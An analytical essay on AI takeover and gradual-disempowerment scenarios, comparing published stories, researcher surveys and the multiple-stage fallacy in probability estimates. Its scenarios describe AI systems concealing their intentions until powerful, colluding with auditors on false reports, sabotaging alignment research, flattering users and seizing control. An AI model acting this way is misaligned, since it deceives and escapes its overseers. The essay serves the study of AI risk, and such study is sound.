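A week after Critch's post, Christiano published *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, which he had written a few months earlier and considered similar to Critch's in many ways. In his version, each machine is individually misaligned because it seeks outcomes that people will approve of in hindsight, whatever is really happening. Rohin Shah compared the two stories in the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research. He thought, and Critch agreed, that both stories depended on a failure of coordination and a failure of alignment, and that neither would remain very plausible if people eliminated either failure or made it much less severe.

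The Production Web therefore depends on two separate premises, far fewer than its list of events suggests. "Many owners" and "weak regulation" are both part of the coordination failure, "independent goals" is the alignment failure, and "slow takeoff" isn't needed. Either premise could be false. Governments might agree on limits, or developers might learn to build AI that reliably does what its owners want.

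The two failures are probably correlated, though. Shulman regarded competition as the main reason anyone would give badly aligned systems enough freedom to cause a catastrophe. Suppose, for illustration, that coordination fails in 60% of futures and alignment fails in 40%. If the failures were independent, both would occur in 24% of futures. If alignment instead fails in 55% of the futures in which coordination fails, both occur in 33%. Correlation can't raise the joint probability above 40%, the probability that alignment fails, so good alignment research would still greatly reduce the risk from this story. Shulman thought that reasonably effective alignment of each system with its user would remove most of that risk.

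Critch has since questioned whether the second premise has to involve misaligned AI. In 2021 he estimated at least a 10% chance of human extinction this century through a race to the bottom between cultures, and about a 3% chance of a takeover by a single power. In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024), he put the chance of extinction from losing control of one of the first AI systems with general human-level ability at about 35%. He added 50% for extinction through "industrial dehumanization", in which people gradually hand the economy to machines that may obey their users. He clarified in the comments that the two don't overlap, so the total is 85%. If humanity avoids the first danger, these estimates imply about a 77% chance of extinction from the second.

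In this later account, human extinction doesn't require the AI to disobey anyone, because some of its users are willing to accept extinction for the sake of wealth, short-term goals or a future that belongs to machines. Critch expects between 1% and 10% of people to tolerate the process and to gain power from it as it advances. He bases this partly on conversations with hundreds of colleagues in AI, and guesses that between 1% and 10% of AI developers are comfortable with causing extinction in pursuit of other goals.

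The second premise therefore holds if either the AI systems are misaligned or enough of their owners don't care about humanity's survival. That makes it more likely to hold, but the second possibility is demanding, because those owners are a minority and must prevail over everyone else. A commenter objected that people who would strongly oppose extinction hold most economic and political power. If so, the minority could succeed only if, for a decade or more, the majority failed to recognise the danger or couldn't agree on how to stop it.

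## Gradual disempowerment, a story that does not need misaligned AI

Critch's automated companies become deadly once their goals drift away from what their owners want. *Gradual Disempowerment*, which Kulveit wrote with Raymond Douglas and four other researchers, describes how people could lose control of their civilisation even if no AI system's goals drift. It argues that aligning each system with its designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent this, because economies, states and cultures that can run without people may stop serving them.

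### Why institutions serve people

*Gradual Disempowerment* starts from the claim that today's large institutions serve people fairly well, for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy. Institutions also depend on human labour and thought, so they can't neglect people too badly without harming themselves. Even a dictator has to keep the population able to work and fight, as Mowshowitz notes in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*. This dependence is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

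In the economy, AI replaces workers and then the people who decide what to produce. Restrepo (2025) models an economy in which computers can do all valuable work. As computing power grows, labour's share of national income falls towards zero, and wages settle at the cost of the computing power that could do the same job. Workers might not be poor, since total income could grow enormously, but income would shift from labour, which everyone has, to computing power, which few people own. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) points out that nobody can accumulate brains, while a small group can own most of the capital and an even larger share of AI services.

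A state funded by taxes on AI profits has little reason to keep its citizens represented. Politicians ask AI systems which laws to pass and how to write them, and officials come to see human decisions as slow or as a security risk. Strikes achieve nothing if nobody needs the strikers' work, and automated security forces could put down a revolt. Mowshowitz thinks losing the power to strike or rebel matters more than the change in taxation.

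AI also produces more and more of the culture people consume, including their companionship. Until now, a culture that left its members unable to work or survive tended to die out. If nobody needs human labour, that limit disappears, and ideas that harm people can spread more easily, such as the idea that people should hand over power to AI as fast as possible.

Losses in one domain then speed up losses in the others. For example, voters might try to protect human jobs by law, but companies that profit from automation can spend their growing wealth on lobbying and persuasion. If the companies succeed, they automate further and have more to spend. By the end, people can no longer command resources or influence events, and may be unable to secure even food and shelter.

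This kind of feedback makes a loss bigger but not necessarily total. Suppose each point of influence lost causes another half point of loss through the other domains. An initial loss of 10 points then grows to 20 and stops. If each point causes another 0.9 points, the loss grows to 100, and if each causes a whole point or more, the losses never stop. *Gradual Disempowerment* gives reasons to expect feedback but doesn't estimate its strength.

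### What the story assumes

| Premise | Role in gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|
| Many owners | Required, because the pressure to remove people comes from competition |
| Independent goals | Not required, if this means misaligned AI |
| Weak regulation | Required until people can no longer reverse the process |
| Slow takeoff | Part of the story as told, but the same pressures could act quickly |

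Mowshowitz expects gradual disempowerment to take years rather than decades and thinks the point of no return could come early. Even if AI improves smoothly, the economy may change abruptly. In a model from *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), firms that combine people and machines gradually reduce their human share, but if each firm is either all human or all machine, the human firms can vanish suddenly once machine production becomes cheaper.

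The story replaces misalignment with several other premises. AI has to outcompete people in almost every role. Votes and property rights must fail to protect people whose labour nobody needs, and people must fail to agree on a remedy in time. Mowshowitz thinks another premise should have been stated: owners will increasingly let AI systems act on their own, because those who insist on supervising them will lose to those who don't. People's loss of influence must also be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines permanent disempowerment as losing influence and never again having a realistic way to restore it.

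*Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* (2026) disputes the story's starting point, arguing that institutions had stopped serving most people long before AI arrived. The essay cites Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page's study of 1,779 American policy issues, which found that a majority of citizens generally lost when it disagreed with economic elites or organised interests. If so, voting is a weaker safeguard than the story assumes. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper, is more hopeful, on the grounds that people will still be able to elect representatives and regulate AI after automation.

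Jedlička doubts that people would give up their influence without resisting. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Those revolts had little lasting effect, but many of the workers AI displaces are skilled professionals who may be better at organising. Jedlička also objects to the paper's prediction of a global outcome, because Europe, China and the United States have very different institutions and are already adopting AI at different speeds. If one large country kept its people in control, the disempowerment would not be global, unless rivals could overpower that country.

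### Davidson's objection

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Tom Davidson, a researcher at the nonprofit Forethought, agrees that people will stop earning wages, that culture could evolve in dangerous new directions and that states will have less reason to look after ordinary citizens. He also accepts that people could lose power without any AI deliberately seeking it. But he thinks the convincing versions of the story either rely on misaligned AI or end with power in the hands of a few people.

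Davidson's main objection is economic. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human and can have AI invest it for them. If AI systems do earn wages, competition may push their pay down to their running costs because they are easy to copy, leaving them nothing to save. Governments could also tax their income at more than 50%. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a path from widespread job losses to people who can't afford to survive. Davidson's objection applies to that step, since somebody still receives the income.

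People with money would also decide which culture sells. Davidson expects those who fall for addictive or manipulative content to do visibly badly and lose status, while others copy the people who flourish. He also notes that a few dozen people control the leading governments and AI companies. If alignment is solved, truthful AI advisers could warn them that they were about to lose control and help them reach a deal. He guesses that everyone being disempowered despite solved alignment is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

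The story is most distinctive if AI is slightly misaligned, meaning that it serves people imperfectly but doesn't try to take over. Davidson doubts that AI would stay that way. Over several years, millions of AI systems could work on alignment research. If they were reasonably well aligned, they would probably make the next systems better aligned, and if they sabotaged the research, the danger would be an ordinary AI takeover. He concedes that the systems might do neither and instead earn good scores without helping much. He also thinks people could respond to a gradual process as it unfolded, whereas a takeover or coup might leave them no time.

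Davidson then tried to build a stronger version of the story. In his first attempt, about 20 leading AI companies and several rival blocs compete so fiercely that people have to use AI systems that divert more than 99% of their output to the systems' own worthless projects. People adopt ideologies that make this seem acceptable. He found this story coherent, but the AI in it is misaligned. In his second attempt, companies could build truthful AI but sell flattering systems instead, because customers prefer them and honest ones would embarrass the seller. Eventually even the companies' own leaders lack good advice. He found this more convincing than he had expected but still unlikely, because customers can check many of an AI system's answers and employees would have strong reasons to want truthful models for themselves.

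### Aligned with whom?

Kulveit replied in the comments on Davidson's essay that the story works even if AI does what its developer wants and approves, and handles conflicts between those wants reasonably well. He expects the AI systems inside an institution to serve the institution, which isn't the same as serving the people in charge of it. If a government's AI systems serve the state, officials may approve decisions they don't really make. If the systems serve the president personally, the republic becomes a dictatorship, which Kulveit expects the state and its citizens to resist.

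Davidson asked why officials wouldn't foresee this and change the systems' goals. He also asked why an AI that served the state wouldn't pursue the state's formal purposes, such as protecting its people. Kulveit's distinction explains how an AI could be obedient without answering to any particular person, but not why the institution's aims would come to conflict with everyone's interests.

Kulveit used the British monarchy to show how formal power can become empty. The tax office still collects revenue in the king's name, but he has almost no say over tax levels or government spending. Another commenter objected that this change was hardly peaceful. Charles I was executed and James II was deposed, and later kings gave up their remaining powers with those examples in mind. The commenter therefore saw the closest parallel as AI systems violently taking over a few countries and the rest surrendering.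 The commenter allowed that writers such as Voltaire had also persuaded some aristocrats to accept reform. AI-made culture might similarly persuade people to give up power, but even if people who favoured human control funded only 1% of it, their share might be engaging enough to compete.

On the economy, Kulveit replied that owning shares protects people only as long as the state enforces property rights. Davidson answered that everyone already relies on the state for this. Another participant, writing on Kulveit's behalf, pointed out that someone who loses their savings today can still work, while a pensioner who loses a pension may starve. Kulveit has since criticized economists more broadly, arguing in *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens* (2026) that they often let AI change the numbers in their models while assuming that the structure of society, including secure human ownership,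 stays much the same.

Richard Ngo's *Economic efficiency often undermines sociopolitical autonomy* (March 2026) gives a reason to worry about people who are rich but dependent. Ngo defines autonomy roughly as the ability to survive and pursue one's plans even when others are hostile. He argues that economists tend to overlook it because its benefits are hard to measure. The United States, for instance, gained from moving manufacturing abroad but came to rely on China for much of its military supply chain. Ngo doesn't discuss Kulveit's paper, and he grants that economic thinkers were right about how widely AI would spread and how much money it would attract. By his definition, though, a population that lives on dividends while machines run the economy, the police and the army has lost its autonomy, even if its income hasn't fallen.

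That makes Davidson's shareholders vulnerable, but it doesn't explain who would take their money. In the comments on *Gradual Disempowerment*, a critic listed three features of today's world that make the scenario less likely, and a coauthor replied that the one concerning AI rights would start to break down first. If AI systems could own property, they could accumulate wealth without breaking any rules. This is plausible, but governments would have to grant those rights or at least tolerate the ownership. The critic was unconvinced and asked how shareholders would lose their purchasing power, and why no politician would win by promising to feed people instead of building monuments to AI.

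Mowshowitz, who was answering the economist Tyler Cowen rather than Davidson, relies on competition instead. He argues that every person, company and government will have to let AI act freely or lose to someone who does, so human ownership will soon mean little. Davidson's essay contains a good answer, which is that an owner can stop supervising an AI system altogether and still tell it to make as much money as possible for the owner. Christiano made much the same objection to Critch's story, and it is equally strong here.

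### Good advice that people don't follow

The most distinctive claim in "Gradual Disempowerment" is that people might not agree to stop even if aligned AI systems gave everyone excellent advice, which should help them notice the danger. One of its authors suggested in reply to Davidson that powerful people might knowingly accept a bargain in which they stay rich for a hundred years and their AI then takes over their domain. Others would have to accept similar bargains to keep up. Even when everybody would gain from cooperating, they may disagree about how to divide the gains.

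Davidson replied that an owner could hand over to an AI that represented the owner's interests, so the bargain seemed to involve misalignment. His critic disagreed, because people who face a real trade-off may choose the short term. But the critic's deeper worry was that safe AI would perform much worse than unsafe AI. Competition would then keep people from using safe AI even after researchers had worked out how to build it, so this version of the story again involves misaligned AI.

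The researcher Steve Byrnes raised a different difficulty, which he called the "Law of Conservation of Wisdom". An AI that only satisfies people's preferences will not make unwise people wise. Someone may want a good future but also want to keep a cherished belief or avoid thinking about an unpleasant subject. An adviser can't satisfy all of these wishes, and it can change what the person chooses by drawing attention to some wishes over others. Developers could train AI to favour the preferences that people would endorse on reflection, but then the developers would need to be wise themselves, and the AI would be deliberately changing its users' minds.

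Byrnes was undecided about how much this matters. Another commenter argued that the loss might be only partial, since people who listened to good advice would keep their share of influence and could help the rest. If only 1% listened, people might keep a hundredth of the control they could have had, which would still be an enormous loss.

Some evidence suggests that people like advice that weakens their judgment. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), by Sharma, McCain and colleagues, two of whom also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, searched 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude for ones that could distort a user's beliefs or values, or lead the user to act against those values. Some users, for example, asked for word-for-word scripts for romantic messages and apparently sent them unchanged. The most common severe risk, distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

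In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for harm received higher approval than average. They also seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though the mix of people giving feedback may have changed. The ratings support Davidson's idea that the market could favour flattering AI. But the study measures potential harm to individuals, and people who take bad romantic advice don't necessarily lose any influence over the government.

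### Models of the process

Sahoo's *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) tries to describe the process formally. It proposes a causal chain in which people delegate to AI because they are less efficient than it is, lose skills as a result, and then find it increasingly hard to resist further delegation. If this is right, delegation itself makes a failure to coordinate more likely, so the two are not independent.

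*The enrichment paradox* (2026) models skill loss, assuming that learning requires practice and some existing ability, and that people forget what they don't use. In the model, people become dependent on AI suddenly once its capability passes about 0.85 on the model's scale, and this dependence is hard to reverse. Requiring them to do 20% of tasks without AI preserves most of their ability. As a real example, the paper cites doctors who used AI during colonoscopies for 12 weeks and then found 21% fewer precancerous growths without it. The model supports the claim that gradual progress can have sudden, lasting effects, but a society could lose many skills and still keep control of its institutions.

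*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) proposes an index for one person who consults an AI adviser:

Disempowerment = what the person could achieve alone − what the person can expect to achieve after dealing with the adviser

The index measures both quantities against the person's original goals, so a positive result means the adviser has left the person worse off by their own standards. The model does not yet cover changes in the goals themselves. This is an important gap for Kulveit's argument, in which culture changes what people want. Researchers still have no agreed way to measure gradual disempowerment across a society. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) concludes that even for military AI alone, researchers still need a formal framework that clearly defines gradual disempowerment.

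### More probable, or only less specific?

Under the conjunction rule, removing a premise from a story can't make the story less probable, provided nothing replaces that premise. But *Gradual Disempowerment* makes the more demanding claim that people could lose control even if AI is aligned. In that version, obedient machines, informed leaders and the legal owners of almost everything must together produce an outcome that nearly all of them would oppose. Misalignment isn't necessary to the story, but on Davidson's estimate it still accounts for most of the story's probability.

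Estimates also depend on how broadly the outcome is defined. One commenter on the paper put the chance of "something in the ballpark of" gradual disempowerment, extreme concentration of power and loss of democracy at about 40%, compared with about 10% for a direct takeover by scheming AI. The first figure includes futures in which a few people rule everyone else, which Davidson also considers a serious risk, so we can infer little from it about the chance that every human loses power.

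In the discussion of Davidson's essay, one participant relayed a description of the story as "indefinite pessimism". Misalignment is a definite reason to expect disaster, but it may turn out to be false. Gradual disempowerment is vaguer about what will go wrong, but the participant thought it gave a more robust reason to expect trouble. One of the paper's defenders compared this to playing a chess master, who will predictably win even though nobody knows which moves they will make. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a chess master is trying to win, while nobody in this story has to be trying to defeat humanity. The prediction depends on competition being strong enough to overcome what almost everyone wants, so it matters that the story is vague about what will go wrong.

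The same participant also argued that if the economy still needed people, even badly misaligned AI might stop short of catastrophe, much as most terrible governments have kept most of their citizens alive. People would lose that protection once the economy no longer needed them. One of the authors likewise said he was interested in gradual disempowerment partly because it makes an AI takeover more likely. Adding separate estimates of the two risks would therefore count some futures twice.

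## Seven takeover stories compared by what they assume

*Gradual Disempowerment* drops the premise of misaligned AI but needs several others in its place. Older stories also replace some premises with others. *Distinguishing AI takeover scenarios* (Clarke and Martin, 2021) compares seven stories in which AI systems with goals that people would not want end up making the most important decisions about the future. It sorts them by whether AI ability jumps suddenly, whether one system takes over or many do, and how the systems' goals go wrong.

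Goals can go wrong in two ways. In outer misalignment, the training objective rewards the wrong thing, such as a fall in reported crime. In inner misalignment, the system ends up with a goal other than the one its training rewarded, as Christiano's influence-seekers do.

Five of the seven stories come from Christiano and Critch. In the sixth, the classic "brain in a box" story that most readers remember from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a single system rapidly becomes superintelligent in a world much like today's and takes control. The seventh, by Daniel Kokotajlo, begins with AI spreading gradually through the economy. One system then buys more computing hardware, improves itself and becomes powerful enough to defeat humanity and every rival AI.

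In a second post, which Martin summarises in *How plausible are AI takeover scenarios*, the pair compared the same stories on four more points: which decisions people must get wrong, how strong the incentives to deploy dangerous AI are, how capable a system must be to take over, and how far people can correct misbehaviour with incremental fixes. The table combines the two comparisons but omits the decisions.

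| Story | Speed | Who takes over | Misalignment | Competitive pressure | Ability needed to take over | Short-term fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain in a box | Fast | One system | Outer or inner | Unimportant after release | Extreme, starting from almost nothing | No time to try them |
| Flash economy | Fast | Many | Outer | Strong | High, after a build-up | Might work, but no time |
| *What failure looks like*, Part I | Slow | Many | Outer | Strong | Almost none, since people hand over power | Work until AI is too capable |
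| *Another (outer) alignment failure story* | Slow | Many | Outer | Fairly strong | Enough to seize sensors by force | Work for a while |
| Production Web | Slow | Many | Outer, with cruder goals | Very strong | Slightly less than in the row above | Work for a while, but people try less |
| *What failure looks like*, Part II | Slow | Many | Inner | Strong | Lower, because a crisis helps | Mostly fail |
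| Kokotajlo's story | Slow | One system | Outer or inner | A race for dominance | Very high, to beat rival AI | Too slow for the leading project |

The decisions differ mainly in timing. In the brain-in-a-box story, the fatal mistakes come early, when someone builds the system and either releases it or fails to contain it. In the slow stories, companies repeatedly choose to automate, and governments respond inadequately to successive warnings. Clarke and Martin consider a story less plausible if it requires many decisions to go wrong, and more plausible if it ends the same way whatever people decide at most stages.

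### Stronger competition or more capable AI

The main finding is that slow stories need stronger assumptions about competition and weaker ones about what AI can do. In a fast story, the takeover is over before anyone can respond, so the author doesn't have to explain why people kept using the system. But the system must be able to seize power from a very weak starting position. In a slow story, people have already let AI systems run factories, drones and much of the economy by the time the systems try to take over, so the systems need far less ability to succeed. The author must explain why so many companies and governments kept deploying them for years.

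The premises can therefore substitute for one another. If competition is weaker and people make better decisions, a disaster requires AI that is more capable and harder to align. Suppose misaligned AI is in wide use, and it takes over if competition keeps it deployed for years or if it is capable enough to win quickly. If these conditions are independent and each has a 40% chance, the chance of a takeover is 64%. A critic who assumed both were required, because both appear in published stories, would multiply their probabilities and get 16%.

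Replacing one premise with another supports the general prediction of catastrophe more than it supports any one story. The Production Web, for example, still needs very strong competition. The comparison also doesn't show that every premise has a substitute. All seven stories involve misaligned AI, but Clarke and Martin defined takeover in a way that excluded anything else.

They also invented new stories by changing one or more assumptions. In one, the AI that takes over is barely more capable than its rivals overall but is exceptionally good at one thing, such as manipulation or cyberattacks. This story doesn't assume a huge concentration of research effort, but it does assume that human society has a weakness that a fairly narrow system can find and exploit. Another resembles the variant of Flash War in which loyal military AI systems blunder into ruinous wars. Even in this story, something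 must have gone wrong with the systems' goals, since their operators can't simply tell them to stand down.

Nobody knows how much ability a takeover would require. Clarke and Martin describe two conflicting intuitions. One, from economics, is that a project would need a substantial fraction of the world's resources before it could outcompete everyone else. The other, from history, is that much less might be enough. In 1920 Hitler controlled a tiny share of the world's output, and twenty years later he controlled a significant part of its resources, without being vastly more intelligent than other people. If the historical intuition is closer to the truth, the fast stories require less capable AI than they seem to.

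### The problem of warning shots

If misaligned systems operate for years, some will probably cause visible accidents before the final disaster. These "warning shots" give people a reason to stop, so a story with more of them has to assume stronger competition to explain why people continue.

Clarke and Martin rank the slow stories of outer misalignment partly by how much of the world the training objective covers. In Part I of *What failure looks like*, the objective draws on so many measurements and human judgments that life keeps looking fairly good and few failures become obvious. They gave perhaps an even chance that some people would survive in that story, though without much power. The companies in the Production Web pursue a much cruder objective, roughly maximum output. Training therefore punishes fewer of their harmful actions, and accidents are more frequent or more severe, so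 the pressure to carry on despite them must be greater.

*Another (outer) alignment failure story* falls between the two, and the posts disagree about how much competitive pressure it assumes. One suggests that it needs somewhat more pressure than Part I, or faster progress, because it contains more accidents. According to the other, it has less pressure because people in the story put more effort into repairs. Both readings are reasonable, so even careful readers can't tell from the text exactly how much competition the story assumes.

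The premise can become demanding when a story includes many accidents. If each accident independently has a 30% chance of making governments halt deployment, deployment survives five accidents about 17% of the time and ten about 3% of the time. It would have an even chance of surviving ten only if each accident had less than a 7% chance of causing a halt.

But the independence assumption is doubtful, because governments that have ignored four accidents will probably ignore a fifth. Suppose instead that in half of all futures competition is so intense that no accident halts deployment, and in the other half each accident has a 60% chance of halting it. The first accident still has a 30% chance overall of halting deployment, but deployment now continues through all five accidents about half the time. Most of the uncertainty is about which kind of future we are in, and each additional accident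 adds little to it.

Each kind has a historical precedent. It would have been strange if the United States and the Soviet Union had used nuclear weapons in every war of the 1950s where they offered a temporary advantage, and just as strange if the whole world had stopped burning more fossil fuels in the 1960s, at the first plausible evidence of climate change. Clarke and Martin think the better comparison for AI depends on how soon the damage follows the profits, and on whether it falls on the people responsible or on everyone. AI that enriches its owners for years and harms the public later would look more like fossil fuels, while an AI system that immediately attacked its own developer would be closer to the nuclear case.

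How well short-term fixes work also affects the number of warnings. If people can keep correcting AI systems however capable they become, there may be no catastrophe. If fixes never work, early accidents will accumulate and might persuade people to stop. The most dangerous case is in between, where fixes work on weaker systems, people grow confident and hand over more decisions, and the fixes then fail on stronger systems. Clarke and Martin thought in 2021 that, at least for outer misalignment, AI development was heading for this middle case unless someone found better techniques. A slow story therefore depends on alignment being neither too easy nor too obviously hard.

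Warnings may also be rare because AI systems conceal their intentions. In Christiano's story of outer misalignment, a factory's AI colludes with the auditors to produce a false earnings report. If the factory's AI and the auditors' AI could plan far enough ahead, they might predict that someone would eventually catch them, and behave well until they were powerful enough for that not to matter. Such a story relies less on competition to explain why people keep deploying AI, but it assumes AI that can plan and conceal its intentions from an early stage.

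Accidents may also do harm without people learning much from them. In Clarke and Martin's story "Compounding Disasters", AI advisers mislead a government and autonomous weapons attack cities. Each disaster leaves society less able to deal with the next, until even fairly weak systems can take over. People can also learn only from accidents they recognise. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) finds that organisations differ in how they define, categorise and report AI incidents, which makes them hard to compare and limits what the field learns from them. If the records never show a clear series of warnings, the slow stories may not need to assume that governments ignore one.

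### What researchers thought in 2020

To find out which stories AI safety researchers believed, Alexis Carlier, Clarke and Jonas Schuett sent a questionnaire to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance in August 2020, and 75 replied. They asked each respondent to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a comparably permanent loss, and to estimate the probability of each of five explanations, plus "other" (*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, 2021).

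| Explanation | Mean share |
|---|---|
| One hostile system quickly becomes able to dominate the world ("Superintelligence") | 16% |
| Many AI systems seek influence (Part II) | 16% |
| AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure (Part I) | 18% |
| War between humans, made worse by AI, or deliberate misuse of AI | 26% |
| Other | 25% |

Clarke and Martin give these figures from the full results. The three takeover stories together received 49% on average, and the median respondent gave them 50%. The 26% for war and misuse doesn't quite match the published summary, in which each of the five named explanations has a mean between 15% and 18%, so the shares are best read as approximate.

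Respondents disagreed strongly, even though the averages were similar. Each explanation got 70% or more from at least one respondent, while 64% of respondents gave 10% or less to at least three. The median respondent rated their certainty at 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. Of the respondents, 69% said they had become less inclined to expect the "Superintelligence" story since entering the field. The survey's organisers noted that this might only mean these respondents now expected some other catastrophe to happen first.

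Each share is conditional on AI causing a catastrophe, so a story's probability is its share multiplied by the probability of such a catastrophe. *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* reports a median estimate of about 10% for that probability, with individual answers ranging from 0.1% to 100%. Someone who gave Part II a 16% share would put its probability at 1.6% if they thought catastrophe had a 10% chance, and at 8% if they thought it had a 50% chance. The shares would stay the same if everyone's estimate of the total risk doubled.

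Multiplying the two group averages doesn't solve this. One respondent might give catastrophe a 50% chance and attribute 60% of that to a certain story, while another gives catastrophe a 2% chance and attributes 10% of that to the same story. Their probabilities for the story are 30% and 0.2%, which average about 15%. Multiplying their average risk by their average share gives only about 9%, because the more worried respondent also gives this story a larger share.

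The categories also overlap, as several survey respondents pointed out. In *Lessons learned running the survey on AI existential risk*, one of the organisers agrees with them and suspects that people had different details in mind for the same story. During testing, one tester would suggest changing whether the stories excluded one another, and the next would ask to change it back. The final wording counted Part I only when neither Part II nor "Superintelligence" also occurred, although Christiano expected the two parts of his account to interact. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues, misaligned AI, misuse and competitive deployment can all contribute to one catastrophe, so a person asked to choose a single explanation may have to choose arbitrarily.

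Some of the "other" answers described variations on the three takeover stories, including "Superintelligence", so adding Parts I and II doesn't establish that these researchers considered multipolar takeover twice as likely as takeover by one system. The questionnaire recorded the views of a concerned and rather uncertain group in August 2020, before Critch's post and *Gradual Disempowerment* were published, so it had no separate category for either.

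More recent surveys ask different questions. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) investigates why experts' estimates of the total risk differ so widely. *Big Picture AI Safety*, a set of interviews with researchers, found that takeover by misaligned AI was the most common story of disaster, though some interviewees stressed gradual disempowerment or the collapse of institutions. It gives an idea of which stories are popular but doesn't give probabilities for them.

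A larger survey does give probabilities, though not for takeover stories. In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 separate risks for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. Assuming organisations and governments carried on as usual, the experts gave "competitive dynamics" a 16.6% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years, and dangerous AI capabilities 21.5%. These figures don't assume that a catastrophe has happened, but they count a million deaths or $100 billion in losses as catastrophic, a much lower threshold than extinction. The survey also lists competition as a risk alongside dangerous capabilities, whereas in most of the slow stories competition is why people deploy dangerous AI.

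## Nate Silver's six stages for Trump and the multiple-stage fallacy

The standard example of stage multiplication gone wrong is "Trump's Six Stages of Doom", an August 2015 article by Nate Silver, a statistician known for forecasting elections. Silver argued that Donald Trump would have to get through six stages to win the Republican presidential nomination. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, an entry in an online encyclopedia, lists them as the free-for-all, heightened scrutiny, Iowa and New Hampshire, winnowing, delegate accumulation and the endgame. Silver gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each stage. Multiplying six chances of 50% gives 1 in 64, so Trump's chance of the nomination came to about 2%.

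By late March 2016 Trump had passed the first four stages. With two stages left at 50% each, Silver's method implied a 25% chance that he would win the nomination. Prediction markets, where people bet on events, put the chance at about 74%, and Trump won the nomination.

### What one surprise can show

Trump's nomination is evidence that Silver's 2% estimate was a mistake, but it isn't proof, because events with a 2% chance happen one time in fifty. A rival forecaster who had said 12% would have given the nomination six times as much probability, so observers should trust the rival six times as much, relative to Silver, as they did before. Someone who had trusted Silver nine times as much as the rival would still trust him 1.5 times as much afterwards.

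The gap between 25% and 74% is more revealing because it concerns how the stages depend on each other. If Trump's chances at the last two stages were still 50% each after four successes, those successes were no evidence of how strong a candidate he was. Suppose instead that Trump had a 10% chance of being a strong candidate, who passes each stage 90% of the time, and a 90% chance of being a weak one, who passes each about 46% of the time. Judged in advance, his average chance at any one stage is still 50%. But his chance of passing all six is 6%, almost four times Silver's figure. After four successes he is probably a strong candidate, and his chance of passing the last two is 59%.

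The comparison with the markets isn't perfectly fair to Silver. In March, traders knew how large Trump's victories had been and which rivals had dropped out, while Silver's method used only the fact that Trump had survived. Correcting the last two stages also wouldn't have changed the original forecast much, because four stages at 50% followed by a 74% chance of passing the last two gives less than 5%.

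Silver's own explanation put less weight on the multiplication. He first blamed assumptions that had turned out to be wrong, but in May 2016 he wrote, "We didn't just get unlucky." According to Business Insider's *NATE SILVER: Why I 'screwed up' on Donald Trump*, he said his big mistake was making early forecasts without a statistical model. Wang (2016) agreed in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened* and quoted Silver's admission that he had "acted like a pundit". Silver also thought he had relied too heavily on how often similar candidates had won in the past, and that a better starting estimate would have been 10% to 12%. To reach that with a combined 74% for the last two stages, he would have needed about 62% for each of the first four.

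Silver was also slow to change his mind, a mistake that doesn't depend on multiplying probabilities. Morris (2016) reports that Silver's team initially compared Trump to earlier flimsy candidates such as Herman Cain, and that Silver still put Trump's chances at only 12% or 13% in early January. Wang, writing for the Princeton Election Consortium in *Did data journalism lose*, thought it had been possible to recognise Trump as a serious contender at some point between July 2015 and January 2016.

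### Yudkowsky's three errors

In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* (2016), Yudkowsky used Silver's forecast as an example and described three errors that usually cause the fallacy.

**Forecasters don't condition far enough on the earlier stages.** Yudkowsky suspected that Silver had pictured the Trump of August 2015 trying to collect delegates, rather than a Trump who had been winning for months. Knowing about conditional probability doesn't fully solve this, because people change their minds much less when they imagine a surprising event than when it happens. So a forecaster asked to assume four unlikely successes may accept the assumption but keep most of the beliefs that made those successes seem unlikely.

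**They ignore alternative routes.** A listed stage may be unnecessary. Yudkowsky thought this mattered little in Silver's case, but Arbital's entry notes that Trump collected so many delegates that he faced no convention fight. Treating such a stage as required makes the estimated probability too low. The same is true of takeover stories in which strong competition can substitute for more capable AI.

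People who commit the multiple-stage fallacy give every stage a middling probability. Many people hesitate to say 98%, especially if they have read about overconfidence. If each of ten stages has a 98% chance given the earlier ones, all ten have an 82% chance. A cautious forecaster who says 90% each time gets 35%. In Trump's case, the market price implied something like 90% for one of the remaining stages and 80% for the other. Yudkowsky pointed out that those figures would have sounded overconfident without a market to support them.

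This tendency lets people lower an estimate by adding stages. Splitting a 50% stage into two equally likely stages should give each about 71%, which leaves the combined probability unchanged. But someone who considers each new stage separately and says 50% again reduces it to 25%. A motivated sceptic can keep splitting stages until almost any event looks impossible, even if readers supply all the probabilities themselves.

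Yudkowsky concluded that people should avoid the method altogether. In a passage that Arbital quotes, he called it "a doomed methodology", because even Silver had gone wrong with it. Nate Soares and Max Harms have since made the same objection to estimates of AI risk that multiply probabilities together.

### In defence of multiplying

The chain rule is a theorem, so multiplying correct conditional probabilities always gives the correct answer. The errors Yudkowsky describes are in the numbers people put into it and the stages they treat as required. One commenter on his post complained that the name "multiple-stage fallacy" blurs this distinction, because it could mean that breaking an event into stages is a fallacy or only that people often do it badly. A critic can then use the name to dismiss an estimate without finding anything wrong with it.

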